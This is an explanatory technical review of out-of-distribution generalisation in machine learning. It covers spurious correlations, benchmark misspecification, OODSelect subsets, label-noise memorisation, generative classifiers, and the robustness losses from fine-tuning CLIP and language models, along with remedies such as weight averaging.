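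Knowing how hospitals differ is more useful, and doesn't require labels from the new one. Staining is the main known difference, so developers can randomly vary the colours of the training patches or convert all patches to a standard colour range. Koh and colleagues describe such methods as reasonably effective, at least in some settings. If the problem is underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues expect constraints like these to improve robustness without lowering ID accuracy, as happened when they removed the time of day from the kidney model. If the objective is misspecified, removing a spurious feature lowers ID accuracy unless the model learns something better in its place. Learning something better seems possible on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues report that the best published methods for it add knowledge of the task, and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy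 that Teney and colleagues found in their experiments.

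## Benchmark subsets where higher accuracy means worse transfer

When more accurate models also do better on shifted data, the reason may be that relying on spurious features did not hurt accuracy under that shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks have this flaw. Salaudeen and a second team then searched such benchmarks and found large groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

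### Shifts that reward shortcuts

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model could therefore miss undiagnosed patients. If a second hospital's X-rays also came mostly from treated patients, a test on those X-rays would favour a model that looks for tubes.

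Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its shifted data. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) had already stated one such condition, which is that the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse on the shifted data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

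A two-feature example shows how weak it has to become. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature has mean y everywhere, and the spurious feature has mean 2y in the training data and by elsewhere. Both have independent noise with variance 1. A classifier adds the core feature to w times the spurious one and answers with the sign of the total, so that

OOD accuracy = Φ((1 + bw)/√(1 + w²)).

Setting b = 2 gives ID accuracy, which is highest at w = 2.

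| Weight w on the spurious feature | Training source (b = 2) | Link half as strong (b = 1) | No link (b = 0) | Link reversed (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

When the link is half as strong, the classifier with w = 2 loses almost eight points but still beats the one that ignores the spurious feature. It falls behind only when b drops below about 0.62. A benchmark can therefore contain a real shift that lowers accuracy and still give higher scores to the models that rely most on the shortcut.

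Salaudeen and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows a clear line is not a good test of reliance on spurious features. The absence of a line is weaker evidence that a benchmark is good, because underspecification can also scatter the models, as it did with the tumour slides.

They then examined datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They judged only a few well specified. To find more well-specified datasets, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to the label. They found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

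Colored MNIST is a simple, artificial example of a shift that meets the condition. It contains handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label in some groups of images and the opposite label in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy on the first kind of group and poor accuracy on the reversed one. Adding another group with the usual link between colour and label left a large gap between the worst and the median accuracy, while adding a group with the reversed link made the gap much smaller.

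### Searching test sets for the reversed pattern

A benchmark can show a clear linear trend overall and still include many images on which shortcuts do harm. Suppose model A classifies 60% of images correctly in both parts of a test set, while model B classifies 90% correctly in the first three quarters and 40% in the remaining quarter. Model B's overall accuracy is 77.5%, which is 17.5 points higher than model A's, even though model B is 20 points less accurate on a quarter of the images.

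Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups:

1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset, varying the design, the starting weights and the training settings.
2. They measured each model's ID accuracy and recorded which OOD examples it classified correctly.
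3. They chose a subset size, S, and gave each OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. They adjusted the weights step by step to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

5. They measured the correlation on the selected examples again, using models that had played no part in the search.

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term in the formula keeps the total weight close to S, and the weights tend to end up near 0 or 1, which determines the subset. The models lie exactly on a rising line if the correlation is 1 and on a falling line if it is −1. The researchers counted any correlation below about −0.3 as an inverse relation and looked for the largest subset that had one.

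| OOD test data | Size of test set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
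| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap photographs, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays are the strongest case and the only one in which the subset exceeds half the test set. The correlation was −0.97 for a subset of 40,000 X-rays (56%), but it weakened quickly in subsets larger than 50,000 and vanished at 60,000.

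The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions are the same with this measure. This holds for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive on the subsets from the fifth hospital and the sketches. There, models with higher ID accuracy did not generally rank lower, and a few unusual models probably produced the negative figure.

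Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the authors, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages come from the largest subsets, where the negative correlation is mostly moderate. With a correlation of −0.46, models that are better on average tend to do worse on the subset, but the best one need not come last.

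### What the selected images have in common

The subset's images from the new camera-trap location showed partly hidden bobcats or came from infrared cameras. The images left out looked like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

The X-rays came with medical records, so the subset could be compared more closely with the whole test set. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole test set. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with these lung-lining conditions or with an enlarged central chest.

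For the other datasets, the evidence that the images belong together is weaker. The researchers asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. For the camera traps, the answers included frost, motion blur and glare, but the method did not give consistent results. Nobody has explained what the selected tumour patches share. However, when the researchers searched for subsets of each size separately, the subsets overlapped more than random choices would.

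### Whether the search created the pattern

A search through thousands of images will find some on which better models happen to do worse. A negative correlation would therefore mean little if it were measured on the same models used to find the subset. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% for the final measurement. In a stricter test, they searched with some families of model designs and measured the correlation on others. On the X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but remained negative.

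They also compared each subset with two others of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the images that models misclassified most often. Random subsets nearly always kept a positive correlation. The most misclassified images were used to check whether the search had simply collected difficult ones. For 40,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.64 on the most misclassified images and −0.97 on the selected ones, so difficulty cannot explain that result. Difficulty may explain more at the fifth hospital, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a rank correlation of −0.74, while OODSelect's subset of that size had one of 0.26.

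These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result, but they don't prove that spurious features are the cause. If a label is wrong, a more accurate model is more likely to give the true answer and be scored as wrong. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines, so the models that best learned the guidelines in the training data could score lower under the new hospital's guidelines.

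The researchers also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on any of the datasets, and the correlations on the selected images were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This is evidence against wrong labels, which should have hurt the better vision-language models too. Different annotation guidelines would not have hurt them, since these models had not learned the first set of rules, so different guidelines and spurious features both remain possible explanations.

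The search also needs the correct label of every image, so a hospital can use it to examine past cases but not to tell whether the next patient belongs to the group for which the better model does worse. That would require a description of the group, such as "patients with lung-lining conditions", which is available for few of these datasets.

### Models that memorise wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can reverse the trend across a whole test set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), first on a version of Colored MNIST in which models judge whether a digit is below five. They flipped some of the training labels at random and trained small networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When they flipped few labels, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy,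 but when they flipped many, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

They repeated the experiment on satellite images of 30 types of object, where the region of the world predicted the type in the training data. They trained more than 400 models with different designs and settings.

| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Exact | Inverse |
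| No noise added | Exact | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Not exact | Positive but weaker |

Stopping training early, using narrower networks or applying stronger penalties on complexity kept the models in the last row from memorising all the labels. Without the noise, the spurious link did not reverse the trend. Further tests suggested that the reversal needed both the link and the noise. A noise rate of 0.5 is very high, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary labelling errors would have the same effect.

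Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to nuisance features, which are unrelated to the correct label. A model cannot use the features that determine the true label to fit a wrong one, so it memorises wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features. On data from the same source as the training data, these features vary at random and their effects partly cancel. But a shift that moves many of them in a harmful direction can overwhelm the useful signal.

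They proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which answer according to whether a weighted sum of features is positive. For an input with a positive score, the probability that the shift changes the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ is the average harmful movement of these features, σ is the random spread of that movement, and C is the highest score before the shift. The result requires C ≤ kτγ.

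Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, the highest score is 2, γ is 0.5 and σ is 1. With 50 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by 2.5 on average, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 22% on these inputs. With 100 features, the average drop is 5 and the error rate is at least about 99%.

More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but raised OOD accuracy only without noise. With noise, the classifier used more nuisance features as the data grew, and OOD accuracy fell. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related when the shift pointed within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and the relation became more positive as the angle grew.

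### When the average is the right measure

If a system will be used on the same mix of cases as the whole test set, its average accuracy is the share of cases it will get right. In the example of models A and B, B is 17.5 points more accurate overall, so it is better for a user who cares only about the total number of errors. B stays ahead as long as the images on which it does worse make up less than 60% of the cases, and they make up 25% of the test set. Some researchers go further and argue that a correlation that holds across all the new data isn't spurious.

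Average performance also gives little reason to abandon ordinary training (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best results on all seven. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that the gains reported for earlier methods came largely from inconsistent testing. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) also describes a lack of clear evidence that specialised methods outperform ERM on standard benchmarks.

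According to the misspecification argument, ERM may do well on these benchmarks because the correlations it uses still predict the label in the test data. If so, the benchmarks cannot show whether a specialised method would help under a harsher shift. The choice between ERM and another method therefore depends on whether the user expects a shift that reverses or greatly weakens those correlations.

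Average accuracy also doesn't show whom a model's errors affect. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a correlation reflecting social bias, such as one between occupation and gender, can appear in both the training and test data. Models that rely on it will score well overall but do worse for the people it misrepresents. A hospital that knows which patients a new model serves worse could keep using the old model for them or have a doctor check their cases.

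### Classifiers that model the whole input

Changing the training method can sometimes raise both ID accuracy and robustness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares ordinary classifiers, which learn the probability of each label given the input, with generative ones, which learn the probability of the input given each label. To classify a photograph, the generative model adds random noise to it, tries to remove the noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, it picks the label that makes the words most probable.

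The OOD score below is accuracy on slides from the new hospital for the tumour dataset, and accuracy on the worst-performing group for the other datasets. For satellite images, the groups are regions in later years.

| Dataset | ID accuracy, ERM | ID accuracy, generative | OOD or worst-group accuracy, ERM | OOD or worst-group accuracy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
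| Tumour slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Portraits, blond hair or not | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better than ordinary classifiers under shift on all five datasets and had higher ID accuracy on three. On the bird and satellite images, both kinds followed the same trend line, with the generative classifiers further along it. On the portraits and comments, the generative classifiers were above the line, so they had effective robustness, but their ID accuracy was somewhat lower. Results on the tumour slides were too noisy to show clearly where they were relative to the line.

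The generative classifier's advantage is smaller against methods that rebalance the training data. On the portraits, one of these methods reached 68.9% on the worst group, half a point below the generative classifier, and its ID accuracy was almost three points higher. On the comments, it reached 58.1% on the worst group with an ID accuracy of 90.1%. The generative classifier scored 3.3 points higher on that group, but its ID accuracy was about ten points lower.

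Li and colleagues think that ordinary classifiers stop learning too soon. Once a model can confidently label most training examples from the background, those examples do little to make it learn the bird's shape. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image. They found support for this explanation by measuring how strongly each example changed the model during training. On the comments, the effect of typical examples soon faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

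They also tested two other explanations. Training an ordinary text classifier to predict both the words and the label barely changed its worst-group accuracy, which was 35.4% instead of 35.7%. A generative classifier of the same design and size reached 61.4%. On the bird photographs, larger ordinary networks did no better than smaller ones.

Generative classifiers are not always better. In one simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and the core feature varied little within each class. A simple generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 training examples, whereas an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

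All the classifiers in the main comparison started from random weights, so the results don't show whether the generative approach would beat an ordinary classifier that had first been trained on a large, varied dataset. Li and colleagues also say that generative classifiers currently take too much computation to be practical, especially for images, because the model has to process each image many times for every possible label.

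## Fine-tuning a broadly trained model for one task

Developers often take a model already trained on a large and varied collection of data (pretraining) and train it further on their own narrower task (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the new task's data, but it can lower the model's accuracy on shifted data. A developer who checks only in-distribution (ID) accuracy will not notice this drop.

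### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Researchers have studied this problem most closely with CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that converts a text into a list of the same length. At each step, the training program takes 32,768 images with their texts and adjusts both networks so that each image's list is more similar to the list for its own text than to the others. For image i, the loss is

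−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each text.

CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

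On shifted images, CLIP was far more accurate than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. They were well above the earlier trend line, and almost no previous method had been so far above it on new photographs.

Some test images might have been among the 400 million training images, which would have inflated these results. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates of the images in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Removing the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

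CLIP still failed on images unlike those it had learned from. It read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling these digits in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and relies on training data so varied that most test images resemble something in it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models, except on natural shifts.

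### Training data as the cause

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number of training images, their source, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time and the loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined these five possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately and concluded that the source of the images explained almost all of it. Taori and colleagues' experiments with smaller fractions of ImageNet had already ruled out the number of images alone as the cause.

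To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained some models on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both groups followed roughly the same trend line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

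The researchers then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no text, using about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, to match different distorted versions of the same photograph. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full collection. Text therefore seems to help mainly by letting developers use varied images without labelling them consistently.

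Changing the wording of the class descriptions did not account for CLIP's robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet's images with losses similar to CLIP's.

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters more than the text, but weaker evidence about which property of the images is responsible. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but they compared a few datasets and did not vary diversity by itself. Their models were also much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this and still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

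### What fine-tuning on ImageNet gains and loses

Radford and colleagues trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images and left the rest of the model unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Robustness declined gradually as they used more labelled images. With 16 images per class, the new layer was as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot classifier but less robust.

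In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) also fine-tuned all of CLIP. Here ID accuracy means accuracy on ImageNet, the fine-tuning target.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
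| Sketches | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet, objects at unusual angles and in varied scenes | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning the whole model raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered average accuracy under shift by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely copies ImageNet, and fell by 3.0 to 12.3 points on the other four test sets. Average effective robustness fell by more than 4.8 points, because the trend line predicts that a 9.6-point gain on ImageNet will come with a gain under shift.

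Fine-tuning settings could change the size of the loss with little effect on ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 under shift. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8, so a developer who chose the rate by ImageNet accuracy would have selected a less robust model.

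### How fine-tuning can distort features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the loss and a remedy. They adapted CLIP and other pretrained models to six datasets and tested them on ten distribution shifts.

| What the developer trains | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
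|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The last layer first, then the whole model | 85.7% | 68.9% |

When a developer fine-tunes the whole model with a new last layer, the features that the earlier layers produce can become distorted as follows:

1. The new last layer starts with random weights or zeros, so the model makes large errors at first.
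2. The training program reduces these errors by changing the last layer and the features together.
3. It changes the features only along directions in which the training inputs vary. In a linear model, each update to the features is a combination of the training inputs, so a direction at right angles to all of them receives no update.
4. The last layer settles on weights that suit the changed features. Inputs from another source still partly depend on the old features, which the last layer no longer fits.

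Suppose, for example, that the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the right feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The last layer multiplies this feature by v, so v should be 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. If the developer trains only the last layer, v moves to 1 and the model is right for every input.

If the developer trains all the parameters from v = 0, the program raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every example. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model's answer is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is exactly right on the training source but 21% too low for an input that varies only in x₂. Starting from v = 2 would end at about x₁ + 1.82x₂, which is 82% too high for the same input. v never reaches 1 in either case, so stopping early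 cannot give the right answer.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general result for two-layer linear models. When the pretrained features are perfect and the new data vary in directions missing from the training data, fine-tuning the whole model from a random last layer gives some OOD error throughout training, while training only the last layer gives none. But if the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning gives lower ID error because it can correct them for the new task.

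Their remedy is to train the last layer first, then the whole model. In the example, the second stage then starts at v = 1, where there is no error left to correct, so the features don't change. With real features, some error remains, but correcting it requires much smaller changes to the model.

Measurements on photographs of animals partly matched the theory. The training and OOD images showed different kinds of animal within each class, such as black bears in one and polar bears in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear theory features do not change at all in directions missing from the training data. Training the last layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

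Stopping earlier did not solve the problem in the real experiments either. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the OOD test labels, which a developer normally would not have, fine-tuning the whole model averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for training only the last layer.

The theory also predicts that fine-tuning the whole model should do better when the distribution shift is small or the pretrained features are poor. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the training data, fine-tuning the whole model reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for training only the last layer. When the researchers started from a model with poorer features, full fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy on the animal photographs, compared with 66% for the last layer alone.

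A random last layer cannot be the only cause of the loss. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which was already good, and fine-tuning still lowered accuracy under shift by 4.8 points. Training just the last layer lowered it by 0.8 points, although the features did not change. Radford and colleagues raised the possibility, without settling it, that some of the loss comes from learning correlations that hold on ImageNet but not elsewhere.

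### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues found that they could recover the lost robustness after fine-tuning by averaging the model's old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_pretrained + αθ_fine-tuned.

Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, it becomes 0.4 at α = 0.5. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. For the CLIP model in the earlier table, accuracy changed with α as follows.

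| α | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.20 | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.45 | 86.6% | 77.2% |
| 0.50 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.65 | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 0.95 | 86.5% | 69.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

From α = 0.45 to α = 0.95, the averaged model beat ordinary fine-tuning both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. Up to α = 0.75, it also beat the pretrained model under shift. A model with the same design can therefore match the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy without losing accuracy under shift.

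The best α depends on the shift, and finding it requires labelled data from the new source. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer doesn't know what to expect. In both columns of the table, the result at α = 0.5 is within half a point of the best result.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues instead start fine-tuning from the pretrained weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. They do not fully explain this, though researchers have seen the same pattern in other networks that share part of their training.

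If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image where it is more accurate. Suppose the pretrained model scores a sketch of a lemon as 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model predicts "lemon".

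The method also worked on datasets where the pretrained model was poor. Zero-shot CLIP was less than 30% accurate under shift on satellite images and camera-trap photographs, but averaging at α = 0.5 added 3.5 and 6.2 points of OOD accuracy to the fine-tuned models. Averaging lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points across six additional shifts, including these two.

### Keeping adversarial robustness as well

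Weight averaging keeps CLIP's accuracy on natural shifts but does not protect against adversarial changes. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet with several methods and measured how far the weights moved relative to their original size. The distance was 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.08 for weight averaging and 0.47 for TeCoA, a form of adversarial training. Methods that moved the weights further generally lost more zero-shot accuracy (correlation −0.82). TeCoA kept 38.75%, compared with 60.40% for weight averaging. But the averaged model had 0% robust accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

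Their own method, GRACE, freezes the pretrained weights and learns small additions to them. It penalises solutions that perform much worse when the weights change slightly, and it penalises differences between the features of clean and attacked images. GRACE had 22.4% robust accuracy against the same attack. Its average OOD accuracy was 57.0%, close to the 57.4% before fine-tuning, while ImageNet accuracy rose by 10.8%. GRACE therefore avoided most of the usual loss of OOD accuracy, but weight averaging had raised accuracy under natural shift above the pretrained level.

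Other work also suggests that adversarial fine-tuning changes more of the model than it needs to. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), researchers replaced CLIP's layers one after another with those of adversarially fine-tuned versions. Replacing the middle and deep layers lowered both ordinary and robust accuracy on pictures of flowers, food and cars. The researchers recommend changing only the shallow layers, and those as little as possible. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's original image-text loss made the model significantly more robust on other datasets than adversarial fine-tuning with the usual classification loss.

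These gains do not necessarily carry over to natural changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned version on natural but difficult images, in tasks including classification and answering questions about pictures. The fine-tuned version did worse in most cases.

Comparisons between training methods can also depend on when training stops. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* compares fine-tuned image models with models trained from scratch to classify images while copying a pretrained model's attention maps. These maps describe how a model combines information from different parts of an image. The copying models seemed less robust than the fine-tuned ones when a rule based on in-distribution accuracy ended training. When they completed their planned training, the gap almost disappeared in two of three runs, because robustness kept improving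 after accuracy levelled off.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Better pretraining does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each version in the same way and tested it on the new task and on general benchmarks.

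Springer and colleagues compared versions of a language model pretrained on different amounts of text. Before fine-tuning, versions pretrained on more text always did better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, roughly the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving scores on that task but lowered scores on some language tests. They call this decline in performance after longer pretraining catastrophic overtraining.

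They did not find the effect in a model with seven billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so a larger model might show the effect after longer pretraining. Some developers have used far more than 430 tokens per parameter, as with Llama-3-8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

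The saved versions also differed in learning rate, because they came from a single run in which the rate was falling. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to predictions of ordinary text in models that had been pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

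The final result depends on the balance between this damage and the benefit of pretraining:

loss after fine-tuning = loss after pretraining + damage from fine-tuning.

Suppose three successive doublings of the pretraining data lower the first term by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, while each raises the second by 0.03. The first two doublings improve the fine-tuned model by 0.07 and 0.02, but the third makes it worse by 0.01. A lower learning rate reduces the damage and delays this turning point, but can prevent the model from learning the new task well.

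Weight averaging can also help language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to models fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. As fine-tuning continues, these models' repeated attempts at a problem become less varied. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, averaging raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. When trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the averaged model also reached higher accuracy on single attempts with less data.

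### Whether gains on one shifted test predict gains on another

Most of these comparisons average over several shifted tests, but a method that helps on one test may not help on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked whether gains on one test come with gains on others. They fine-tuned seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence implies another, as in the BERT experiment. They trained the models on one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during fine-tuning.

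If a model improves on its own task, its scores on several OOD tests may rise together for that reason alone. To remove this common cause, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts each OOD score from ID accuracy. For test d at point t in training, they calculated

e_d(t) = OOD accuracy on d − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy,

and then measured the correlation between these differences for each pair of tests. This is similar to comparing effective robustness on two shifts, but within one model's training instead of across many models.

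The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Results on two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlation also depended on which dataset the model was trained on. Correlations were not consistently stronger in larger models.

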